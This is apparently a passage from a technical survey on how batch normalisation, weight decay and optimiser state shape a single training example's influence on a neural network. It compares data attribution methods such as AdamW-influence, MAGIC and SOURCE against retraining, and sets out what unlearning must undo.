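The study measured influence by training models on random subsets of the data and comparing their predictions for a mislabelled image when the subset included it and when it did not. The differences were consistently large with batch normalisation and more spread out without it. This evidence from retraining shows an example's average effect on the prediction for that same example, but not how the example changed the weights of one particular model or that model's predictions for other images.

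An appendix uses the norm of each example's gradient as a second measure of influence, and mislabelled images had larger norms with batch normalisation. This is weaker evidence, because a gradient norm depends on the convention for the batch statistics and does not show what would happen without the example. The norm is also an ambiguous sign of memorisation, because fitting an example well lowers its loss and tends to shrink its gradient.

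Doan and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, for one channel followed by a linear classifier. In each step on an outlier, the model's confidence in the outlier's label grows $(\gamma/\sigma)^2\kappa^2$ times as fast with batch normalisation as without it, where $\kappa$ is at most 1 and accounts for the gradient that the projection removes. If $\gamma/\sigma$ is 5 and $\kappa$ is close to 1, confidence grows about 25 times as fast. They measured values of $\gamma/\sigma$ above 1 throughout their LeNet models. However, they acknowledge that the size of $\gamma/\sigma$ depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, because batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights before it.

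The experiments do not show that mixing examples causes the extra memorisation. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, group, instance and layer normalisation all increased memorisation compared with no normalisation. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a vision transformer reached 99.9% accuracy on the corrupted data with layer normalisation and 21.2% without it. Layer normalisation does not mix examples, so mixing cannot explain that difference. Batch normalisation may increase memorisation mainly by making a network easier to fit, as the other methods do.

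## Does weight decay wash out old examples or tie them together?

Weight decay shrinks every earlier contribution to the weights by the same factor, so by itself it makes old examples matter less without mixing their influence. It contributes to mixing only when combined with Adam, if the decay is applied as a penalty on the loss, or with normalisation, which can make the length of a layer's weight vector control how much the layer learns from each example.

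### How fast old contributions fade

With $\lambda$ for the decay coefficient, AdamW's update is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat u_{t+1}}+\epsilon}.$$

Weight decay multiplies an earlier update by $1-\eta_t\lambda$ at every later step. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical coefficient $\lambda$ for large language models. With a learning rate $\eta_t$ of 0.0003, the multiplier is 0.99997, so half of an update remains after about 23,000 steps and 1% after about 154,000.

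The fading slows when the learning rate falls. At a constant 0.0003, about 5% of the first update remains after 100,000 steps. If the learning rate instead falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero over those steps, 22% remains. Pagliardini and colleagues found that models remember batches from late in training better than earlier ones, and suggest that the falling learning rate may be the main reason. Their finding does not isolate the effect of weight decay, because a lower learning rate also makes later updates smaller.

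Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrite the update as a moving average:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t + \eta\lambda\,q_t, \qquad q_t = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat u_{t+1}}+\epsilon}.$$

This has the same form as Adam's averages of gradients, except that the weights themselves are the average. The average covers roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ updates, or 33,000 at the settings above. In experiments with image classifiers and a small GPT model, Wang and Aitchison found that the best averaging period stayed roughly constant when measured in epochs. A dataset ten times as large would then need a tenth of the decay for the average to cover the same fraction of the data. If developers keep the decay coefficient at 0.1 and the learning rate the same, longer runs wash out a larger fraction of their early updates.

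Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, multiplied these factors together for two published training runs. For the language model OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training had faded to almost nothing by the end. The same was true of the first 10% for Llama 3 405B, if its weight decay coefficient was 0.1. They conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those periods.

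### Why fading is not erasure

Like a log of updates, the multipliers do not show how an example changed the updates that came later, as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge.

Weight decay can erase almost all of an example's update even though the example still determines the final weight. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the first example moves it to 0.1. Every later example has the gradient $w^3-w$, so its loss has two equally good minima, at −1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the weight settles at 0.949. After 1,000 steps, weight decay has left only about 0.004% of the first update. But without the first example, the weight would have stayed at 0, where the later gradients are zero, so the example's leave-one-out effect is 0.949. If the first example had moved the weight to −0.1 instead, the weight would have settled at −0.949.

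Experiments show that models forget training examples, though weight decay is not the only cause. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into the training data of a language model with 124 million weights, some of them 144 times, and then continued training on other text. After about 12.5 billion more tokens (word pieces), the model was no more accurate on these questions than on ones it had never seen.

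They also continued training with four different decay coefficients. Stronger decay caused faster forgetting, but in all four cases the model forgot faster than the multipliers alone would predict. It also forgot without weight decay. Updates from later text must therefore have caused part of the forgetting, as they do under plain SGD.

When Bordt and colleagues instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage on the inserted questions levelled off above zero. Repeating data does not change the multipliers, so forgetting also depends on what the model trains on next.

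The larger OLMo-7B forgot in a similar way. Training on each question four times raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and 87% of this gain disappeared over the next 25,000 steps. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a model slowly and continuously forgot single batches inserted at nine points in its training run. The loss on an inserted batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, and the paper tentatively attributes this delay to momentum.

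These experiments measure only how well a model does on the inserted text. An example could stop improving performance on its own text and still have changed the model elsewhere, as the first example did in the one-weight model. Bordt and colleagues also warn that models may forget random strings or personal identifiers differently from benchmark questions.

### Decay alone mixes nothing

With a very strong decay coefficient of 0.5, each step of the three-step run under plain SGD keeps 85% of the weight instead of 90%. The discounted pull of $x=1$ falls from 0.081 to 0.072 and that of $x=2$ from 0.18 to 0.17, while that of $x=4$ stays at 0.4. The contributions remain separate and still add up to the final weight, which is now 0.642.

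In the unrolled formula, decay changes each bracket from $I-\eta_tH_t$ to $(1-\eta_t\lambda)I-\eta_tH_t$. The extra term is the same for every example and every direction. Decay doesn't change an example's influence in the step that uses it, as Liu and Li note, because the actual and counterfactual runs have the same weights before that step. Decay also contributes little to the order effects in Sweeney's experiments. To first order in the learning rate, it shifts the final weights by the same amount for every ordering of the data, so the shift cancels in the difference between two orderings.

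### A penalty that passes through Adam

Adding an L2 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, to the loss also shrinks the weights. The penalty's gradient is $\lambda w$, so under plain SGD it shrinks them by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, exactly as weight decay does.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two differ under Adam. Adam adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient and then divides by the square root of the second moment, so a weight shrinks by a fraction of roughly

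$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat u}+\epsilon}$$

per step. The second moment depends on recent data, so recent examples determine how fast older contributions fade.

For a weight whose minibatch gradient from the data is always about 1, the penalty at the settings above gives old contributions a half-life of about 23,000 steps. If new data has gradients twice as large, the half-life doubles. In the earlier illustration, a single unusual example raised the gradient from 1 to 100. That would cut the rate of shrinking to about 30% of normal, and the rate would still be well below normal hundreds of steps later. Throughout that time, the weight would keep more of the contributions of all earlier examples, whether or not they were related to the unusual one.

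AdamW avoids this by applying the decay directly to the weights. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no penalty strength can reproduce the same training run as direct decay unless the optimiser scales every weight's gradient equally. In their image-classification experiments, AdamW reduced the test error by about 15% relative to Adam with the penalty.

Loshchilov and Hutter point out that common software libraries implemented the L2 penalty but often called it weight decay, so anyone reconstructing an older training run needs to know which of the two it used.

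### When only the direction of the weights matters

With batch normalisation, doubling the weights that produce a channel's activations also doubles the standard deviation the layer divides by, so the output stays the same (ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$). The loss is therefore scale-invariant in those weights, so $L(cw)=L(w)$ for any positive $c$.

This has two consequences for the gradient. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$, and then setting $c$ to 1, gives

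$$w\cdot\nabla L(w) = 0,$$

so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to $w$ instead gives

$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\nabla L(w),$$

so the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, use the loss $x^2/(x^2+y^2)$ as a small example. At the weights (1, 1) its gradient is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to them. At (2, 2) the loss is the same, but the gradient is (0.25, −0.25).

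Only the direction of the weights affects the output, so we can measure learning by how far each step turns them. Let $\tilde g$ be the gradient for weights of length 1 in the current direction. At length $\lVert w\rVert$, the gradient is $\lVert w\rVert$ times smaller, and a step of a given size turns a longer vector less. The angle, in radians, is therefore about

$$\frac{\eta\,\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,\lVert\tilde g\rVert.$$

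*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) derives the effective learning rate for SGD, $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. For Adam it is $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$, because Adam already corrects for the gradient becoming smaller.

In such a layer, weight decay alone cannot wash out old examples. If the gradients stopped and only decay continued, the weights would shrink towards zero but the model's predictions would stay the same. Decay reduces the influence of old examples only by shortening the weight vector, so that later updates turn it further.

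### Where growth and decay balance

A step perpendicular to the weights makes them longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. Without decay, the weights therefore keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that in an image classifier trained with SGD, the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without decay, but with decay it stayed roughly constant between planned changes in the learning rate. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that it also fell in language models trained with Adam and no decay.

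Under plain SGD, a step adds $\eta^2\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the squared length, and decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The two cancel when

$$\lVert w\rVert^4 = \frac{\eta\,\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2}{2\lambda}.$$

Substituting this length into the formula for the angle gives a turn of

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

per step. The size of the gradient has cancelled out. With $\eta\lambda = 0.00003$, the turn is 0.0077 radians, or 0.44 degrees.

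This angle and the half-life describe the same process. If each turn is in a random direction, the overlap between the current direction and an old one is multiplied at each step by $\cos\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, which is about $1-\eta\lambda$, so it halves in about 23,000 steps, just as an old update does.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the calculation to other optimisers by treating the gradients as mostly noise. For AdamW they obtained

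$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

which is 0.10 degrees per step at the same settings with $\beta_1=0.9$. Momentum makes consecutive turns point in similar directions, so over many steps the weights still turn about as far as they would under plain SGD.

The predicted angle closely matched measurements from the scale-invariant layers of a ResNet-50 image classifier and a modified GPT-2. For Adam with an L2 penalty, the angle also depends on the size of the gradients, and in one image classifier it varied about thirtyfold between layers.

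Transformers are only approximately scale-invariant, although Kosson and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-2 often came close to the predicted angle. Training may also end before the weights reach the balance, or the falling learning rate may disturb it. Under AdamW, the squared length of the weights approaches its balanced value with a half-life of about 11,600 steps at the settings above. If the learning rate falls faster than the weights can shrink, their length remains too large and they turn too little.

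### How one example shortens later turns

The gradient size cancels out only once weight growth and decay balance, so an example that suddenly lengthens the weights still affects how much the model learns from later examples.

Suppose the weights have length 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and every ordinary example has a gradient of size 1 at that length. Each ordinary example then turns the weights by about 5.7 degrees, and a decay coefficient of 0.05 keeps their length steady. An unusual example with a gradient of size 10 moves the weights by 1, at right angles to their direction. This increases their length to about 1.41, so the next ordinary example turns them by only 2.9 degrees.

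The table shows the later turns as a percentage of what they would have been without the unusual example.

| Steps after the unusual example | With decay | Without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 35 | 63% | 60% |
| 100 | 84% | 71% |
| 200 | 97% | 79% |

With decay, the unusual example reduces the total of the later turns by about 40 ordinary turns. Normalisation ties the examples together, and decay makes that tie fade sooner. Without decay, the extra length would never go away, and its effect would shrink only as further updates lengthened the weights.

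Li and colleagues give a general version of this for SGD. In their continuous-time approximation, the fourth power of the length is a fading sum of the sizes of past gradient noise, in which each contribution is multiplied by about $1-4\eta\lambda$ per step. Like Adam's second moment, the length depends on past gradients and reduces the size of later steps. But the length is part of the weights, so resetting the optimiser state would not remove it.

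The type of normalisation determines which weights share this effect. Kosson and colleagues note that batch normalisation makes each neuron's weights scale-invariant on their own, while layer normalisation makes only the whole layer's weights scale-invariant together. With layer normalisation, an example that mainly changes one neuron can therefore reduce how far every neuron in the layer turns.

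A single example should have less effect under AdamW, because dividing by the second moment limits how far one large gradient can move the weights. But any extra length it adds to the weight vector would have a half-life of about 11,600 steps, compared with 690 for its contribution to the second moment.

Some newer optimisers hold the length of the weights fixed instead of relying on decay. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, rescale each weight matrix to its original length after every step and give every update a fixed length too. On language models with 1.2 billion weights, Muon with this method was 20–30% more data-efficient than AdamW at reaching the same loss, compared with about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay.

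An example can no longer affect later ones through the length of the weights. But fixing the length of the update makes examples in the same step affect each other's influence, because the more one example contributes to the update's direction, the less of that fixed length is left for the others.

### When regularisation limits an example's influence

Decay can also make it easier to prove that one example had little influence. This works best when the loss is convex, meaning its curvature is never negative, as in logistic regression. In the unrolled formula, decay and positive curvature both bring the actual and counterfactual runs closer together, as long as the learning rate is small enough that updates don't overshoot.

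Suppose training uses plain SGD and the example's gradient is never longer than $G$. Even if the example appears in every minibatch, the distance between the two runs satisfies

$$\lVert w_{t+1}-w'_{t+1}\rVert \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,\lVert w_t-w'_t\rVert + \frac{\eta G}{B}.$$

The distance therefore cannot exceed $G/(\lambda B)$, however long training lasts. With $G=1$, minibatches of 100 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, this limit is 0.1. Without decay, and with a learning rate of 0.01, the limit would grow by 0.0001 per step and reach 1 after 10,000 steps. Methods for certified unlearning use this kind of contraction to prove an upper limit on an example's remaining influence.

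Neural networks can have negative curvature, which pushes the two runs apart. In the earlier example with a curvature of −0.1, a decay coefficient of 0.1 would be just enough to stop the difference from growing, and 0.2 would shrink it to 37% of its original size over 100 steps.

Weight decay strong enough to make the loss convex everywhere may ruin the model. In the one-weight example with two minima, a coefficient above 1 would make the combined loss convex and remove the first example's effect. But the weight would then end at 0 whatever the data, far from either minimum.

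In scale-invariant layers, decay can make small differences larger. Shrinking the weights makes the curvature grow in proportion to $1/\lVert w\rVert^2$, so a learning rate that was safe before can become too large. Li and colleagues ran gradient descent with strong decay on the loss $x^2/(x^2+y^2)$ from two almost identical starting points, and the runs diverged from each other as the weights approached zero. They saw similar instability in an image classifier trained on 1,000 photographs, using all of them in each step, where the loss repeatedly rose from nearly zero to high values.

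Even so, a model's typical behaviour may stop depending on its early history. Li and colleagues conjecture that the distribution of a normalised network's outputs for any input no longer depends on where training started after a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. They tested this on handwritten digits with three schedules for the learning rate and decay, running each 500 times. Once $\eta\lambda$ was the same for all three schedules, the average errors became almost identical.

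If the conjecture also covers starting points that differ because of one early example, enough further training without that example would remove its effect on this distribution. The experiments do not test this directly, because they varied the training schedule but not the data. Even if the effect on the distribution disappeared, the example could still affect a particular model, because two runs with the same distribution of possible outcomes can end up with different weights.

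## How accurately can one example's effect be estimated?

Anyone who can repeat a training run exactly can measure one example's effect by repeating the run without it. Estimates that avoid retraining range from almost perfect to hardly better than chance. The almost perfect results come from fairly short runs and from removing many examples at once. Estimates for single examples at ordinary learning rates are much less accurate.

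### What "intractable" means

The exact leave-one-out effect can be calculated for a nonlinear model, but it takes a lot of computation because each example needs its own training run. Deng and colleagues call the calculation intractable for such models, yet they did it in four set-ups with small image classifiers. In each set-up, they retrained the network once for each of the 4,992 training examples.

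These retrained models are also the standard for judging an estimate. Researchers predict how much leaving out an example would change the loss on a test example. They then retrain without it, using the same starting weights and minibatches, and compare the predicted change with the actual change. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the effects in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

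Many studies remove random groups of examples instead of single ones, and predict each group's effect by adding up the estimated effects of its members. The rank correlation between predicted and measured group effects is called the linear datamodeling score. Bae and colleagues use it because leave-one-out measurements on neural networks take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret. A method can score well on groups and still estimate the effects of individual examples poorly.

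### Following one gradient through AdamW

Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, estimates the effect of leaving one example out of one training step. It subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the example's gradient from the minibatch gradient, so $\alpha=0$ is the actual run and $\alpha=1$ is the run without the example in that step. It calculates how fast everything later in training changes with $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$, and assumes that this rate stays constant up to $\alpha=1$.

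The change in the gradient first alters both moments. The method treats the second moment as changing at a constant rate with the gradient, which is only approximately right because it leaves out the square of the change. If the minibatch gradient is 3 and the example contributes 1 of it, removing the example lowers the square from 9 to 4, a change of 5, but the method predicts 6.

The joint equation for the weights and both moments then carries these changes to the end of training. The method scores every training example in one pass by working backwards from the last step. This takes about three times as much memory and computation as the same calculation for plain SGD, because it tracks three numbers per weight.

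To keep the computation manageable, the method approximates each Hessian with products of the examples' gradients and, for all but the smallest network, tracks only a random selection of the weights. For the language models, Deng and colleagues averaged the results from ten such selections.

The table shows rank correlations between the estimated effects of training examples and the effects measured by retraining, for models trained with AdamW. The small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. The measurements cover 200 training examples for each small network and 50 for each language model.

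| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
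| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Accounting for the optimiser improves the estimate in every row. When Deng and colleagues instead trained the convolutional network with plain SGD, at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula was more accurate, reaching 0.808 while AdamW-influence reached only 0.036.

The highest correlations come from runs in which the model hardly changes. The digit networks trained for 78 steps, and an Adam step is usually no larger than the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 each weight could move by only about 0.0008 in total. Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network at a rate of 0.001 in their own data-selection experiments, and the correlation at that rate was 0.205. At a rate of 0.01, the correlation fell to 0.043 for the fully connected network and 0.048 for the convolutional network.

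Accuracy also falls as more training follows the example. In both small networks, the method ranked the examples within a minibatch almost perfectly if the minibatch came near the end of training, even at the highest of three learning rates. For GPT-2, doubling the text, and therefore the number of steps, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001. At 0.00001, the correlation fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

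These tests leave the example out of only one step. GPT-2 trained for three epochs, so the retrained model still used the example in the other two. The correlations therefore do not measure how well the method would predict a run that never used the example.

### Three kinds of error

Deng and colleagues divide the error in such estimates into three kinds:

- **Configuration error** arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, for example SGD instead of AdamW, or the wrong learning-rate schedule.
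- **Algorithm error** comes from approximations in the calculation, such as assuming that effects are proportional to $\alpha$.
- **System error** comes from rounding and from graphics processors that do not give exactly the same result each time. It affects retraining too, so a better formula cannot remove it.

In the fully connected network, once the formula matched the optimiser, nearly all the remaining error came from estimating the change in the weights. The other sources, including system error, were small.

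Deng and colleagues attribute this remaining error to the assumption of proportional effects, and the error's growth with the learning rate is consistent with that. But the two approximations that make the method practical also contribute to the error. At a learning rate of 0.000001, where effects should be very nearly proportional, the correlation reached 0.948 in the fully connected network but only 0.767 in the convolutional one. Tracking only some of the convolutional network's weights may explain part of that gap.

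They also derive a way to predict which estimates will be poor, without retraining. With $\delta w_t$ for the estimated difference in the weights, the error added to weight $i$ at step $t$ is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert\delta w_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat u_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\,\delta w_t]_i^2}{\hat u_{t,i}}\right).$$

The first term arises because the curvature changes as the weights move, which also happens under plain SGD. The second comes from Adam's use of squared gradients. Summed over the remaining steps, this quantity had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the four set-ups where the model was retrained without each example in turn. A user can therefore use it to identify which scores not to trust.

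### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid approximating the Hessian or tracking only some of the weights. They give each training example $i$ a multiplier $a_i$ on its loss, which is 1 in the actual run and 0 if the example's loss is removed. They also fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the loss on a test example, $f(a)$, depends only on these multipliers. The predicted change from removing a set of examples $S$ is

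$$f(a)-f(\mathbf 1) \approx -\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ means that every multiplier is 1.

The derivatives in this sum are called metagradients, because they pass through the training process. An algorithm called REPLAY calculates them by starting with the test loss and working backwards through every update. At each step, it finds how the multipliers affected that update and how the update affected the final loss. It includes the optimiser's moments in the state it follows, so it accounts for momentum and Adam exactly. It stores only a few of the intermediate states and recomputes the others when it needs them.

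Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random groups from the training data. When they removed 1% of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for a small ResNet, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples, the score was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were also close to the measured losses in absolute size, but they became less accurate as the removed groups grew to 20% of the data.

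The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, it took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. That run estimates the first-order effects of all 50,000 training images on that test image, but every further test image needs its own calculation. Retraining without one example gives the effect of that removal on every test image, but has to be repeated for each example removed. If the training run can be repeated and only one example's effect is needed, retraining is exact and takes less compute.

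### When a derivative predicts a removal

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, so it predicts the effect of removing an example completely only if the loss responds smoothly as the example's multiplier falls from 1 to 0. This can fail on Adam's first step. In the earlier case of two examples with gradients of 3 and −1, that step moves the weight down by one learning rate. Reducing the first example's multiplier doesn't change the step until the multiplier reaches one third, where the average gradient changes sign and the weight moves up instead. The derivative at a multiplier of 1 is therefore zero, although removing the example changes the step by two learning rates.

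Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth enough for their method, so they adjusted the ones they used. For the language models, they added a small constant ($10^{-6}$ for Gemma and $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2) inside Adam's square root, which keeps the update's derivative bounded when the second moment is near zero. For the image classifier, they used log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth alternative to taking the maximum. They list no change to normalisation.

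They also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. This often makes the rest of training smooth enough, but the method cannot measure the effect of any data used in those first steps.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested the exact derivatives on a small ResNet that combines momentum, batch normalisation and weight decay. The network had batch normalisation after each of its eight convolutional layers, and they trained it on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 steps. The score was 0.909 when they removed a random 1% of the images and 0.778 when they removed 5%. Predictions about groups can therefore be accurate even when the three mechanisms are combined.

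In this test, Chen and colleagues removed images by setting the weight on their loss to zero. A zero weight alone leaves an image in the batch statistics, so the score may measure only how well the method predicts the effect of removing the images' losses rather than the images themselves.

### What a group test shows about one example

The two sets of results are hard to compare because Deng and colleagues left one example out of one step, while Ilyas and Engstrom removed hundreds of examples from every step. The gap between 0.09 and 0.96 comes from differences in models, training settings and approximations, as well as in how much data was removed.

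Chen and colleagues partly link the two kinds of test by showing algebraically that, if individual effects add up, the ordinary correlation across random groups equals the correlation across individual examples. In that case, a high group score is indirect evidence that the individual scores are good too.

But the examples with the largest effects count most in that correlation. If a few hundred of the 50,000 images have large effects and the rest have tiny ones, a method can do well on random groups even if it gets the sign wrong for many of the rest. Someone asking about one image would need to know whether its effect was large or tiny. Neither study checked this by removing just one example and retraining.

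### Fewer calculations for many predictions

Chen and colleagues also reduce the computation needed to study many predictions. Differentiation is linear, so one backward calculation can process a weighted combination of test losses as easily as a single loss. For 500 test images, they might process 50 combinations and reconstruct the effects on each image from the results. Each combination also needs a forward calculation to find how much of its result belongs to each image.

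MAGE and SPELL are two proposed ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to reproduce all the effects with the smallest total error. SPELL gives every test example equal importance and is designed to achieve a high linear datamodeling score. The table shows scores for 500 test examples after removing 1% of the training data. The language model has 92 million weights, and the test covers only its fine-tuning on short stories.

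| Method | Backward calculations | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact derivatives | 500 | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.236 | 0.298 |

SPELL with 50 calculations was better than the other low-compute methods tested, but cutting computation tenfold still gives a score more than 60% below the exact method's.

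A small total error can hide large errors for single images. With 500 calculations for 1,000 test images, MAGE's total error was 0.45% of the size of the full table, but its average error for a single image was 45%. The effects on different test images varied in size by more than eight orders of magnitude, so the largest ones determined almost all of the total.

### Long runs and changed recipes

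*MathaMAGICal* tests the exact method on language models trained from scratch. The models had 86 million or 152 million weights and learned from a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic problems. The researchers scored each block of 512 tokens by its effect on arithmetic problems kept out of training.

The method failed on the full run of the smaller model, which lasted 30,518 steps. As the calculation moved backwards, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, or a factor of roughly 50 to 150 every 1,000 steps. For 44.7% of the blocks, the score was not a finite number. Limiting the size of the derivative at each step fixed the overflow but not the predictions, whose linear datamodeling scores were 0.217 and 0.168 for two seeds. With only 12 retrained models for each seed, those scores could easily be chance.

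The effects are still well defined, since the researchers measured them by retraining, but the derivative fails to predict them over such a long run.

The method worked well over short stretches of training. The researchers trained the larger model for another 100 steps from each of four saved checkpoints and scored only the blocks used in those steps. They then retrained from each checkpoint 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time. The median score was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the other, where the model was just starting to solve the arithmetic problems.

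The next table shows how the score depended on the training recipe for the smaller model. Damping is the constant inside Adam's square root.

| What changed | Setting | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps, with 256 blocks each | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| | 200 | 0.28 |
| | 400 | −0.08 |
| Blocks per step | 64 | 0.08 |
| | 128 | 0.85 |
| | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Damping | None | No finite scores |
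| | $10^{-6}$ | 0.96 |
| Optimiser | Muon | 0.84 |

The table does not separate the effects of batch size and run length, because runs with smaller batches also took more steps. The right amount of damping is hard to find. Without damping, no scores were usable, but at $10^{-4}$ the model no longer learned arithmetic in a full run. A high score for one recipe is therefore weak evidence about another, and each new recipe has to be checked against retraining.

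Even accurate scores for individual blocks applied only to the run that produced them. When two runs used the same blocks but a different batch size, optimiser or damping, the rank correlation between their scores was between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed gave similarly low correlations.

Patterns across whole categories of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When all the worked examples were removed from a longer continuation of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the same number of random blocks was removed. Part of that effect may come from format, because only the worked examples were written in the same way as the test.

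### When every run gives a different model

If an example matters in one training run but not in another, its effect on the training procedure is a change in which models training is likely to produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as one draw from a probability distribution over models, and defines an example's influence by comparing the distributions with and without it.

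The usual way to compare the results of training with and without an example is to take the difference between their averages, but an example can change the distribution of results without changing its average. Suppose that with the example, half of all runs end with a test loss of 0.2 and half with 0.4, and that without it every run ends at 0.3. The average effect is zero, but the example makes the outcome less predictable. Comparing the variances would reveal this, and so would the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

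In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the most influential training point depended on how influence was measured. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs and had the largest effect by Wasserstein distance. They also predicted which handwritten digits to remove to make training results less variable, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

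This view also explains some of the poor results in leave-one-out tests. Removing one example from a large dataset usually shifts the distribution very little compared with the variation between seeds. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds and the removal changes its average by 0.0001, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 80,000 independent runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue that a low correlation may reflect noisy measurements rather than a bad estimate. Such noise does not explain the low correlations in Deng and colleagues' study, which kept everything else in the run fixed.

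SOURCE, Bae and colleagues' method for estimating average effects, divides a training run into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature have the same statistical properties throughout each segment. It therefore needs only a few saved checkpoints (six in their experiments) instead of the weights from every step.

A single direction with constant curvature $\sigma$ shows why this saves work. If an example adds the same small gradient $g$ to every update, its effect on the weight after $K$ steps is

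$$-\eta g\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta\sigma)^k = -\frac{g}{\sigma}\Big(1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K\Big).$$

The right-hand side needs no record of the individual steps. As $K$ grows, it approaches $-g/\sigma$. With many weights, the corresponding limit is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient. This is the classical influence function, an older estimate that uses only the finished model.

The effect approaches this limit quickly where the curvature is high, but slowly in nearly flat directions, where the classical formula can greatly overstate an example's effect on a model whose training stopped early. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicts the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that have not converged or that were trained in several stages. But SOURCE can still be slow. In *MathaMAGICal*, it exceeded a 24-hour limit before finishing its first segment.

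Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a related result for neural networks trained with SGD and a suitably falling learning rate. If the weights settle at a local minimum and some technical conditions hold, the unrolled effect approaches the classical influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. That extra component can depend on the history of the run, so it cannot be determined from the finished model alone. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the unrolled and classical estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the extra component had almost no effect on the predictions.

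## What has to be undone to erase an example?

To erase a training example, we have to undo its effect on everything that training carries from one step to the next, including the weights, optimiser state and running statistics. We also have to choose which counterfactual run the result should match, because "the model trained without it" could describe several different runs.

### What the example touched

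| What training carries forward | How the example affects it | How long the direct effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Its gradient moves them | Fades with curvature and weight decay, or stays to the end |
| First moment | Its gradient enters the average | Halves every 7 steps if $\beta_1=0.9$ |
| Second moment | It changes the squared gradient that enters the average | Halves every 690 steps if $\beta_2=0.999$ |
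| Step counter | Removing it may remove a whole step | Matters mainly in the first few thousand steps |
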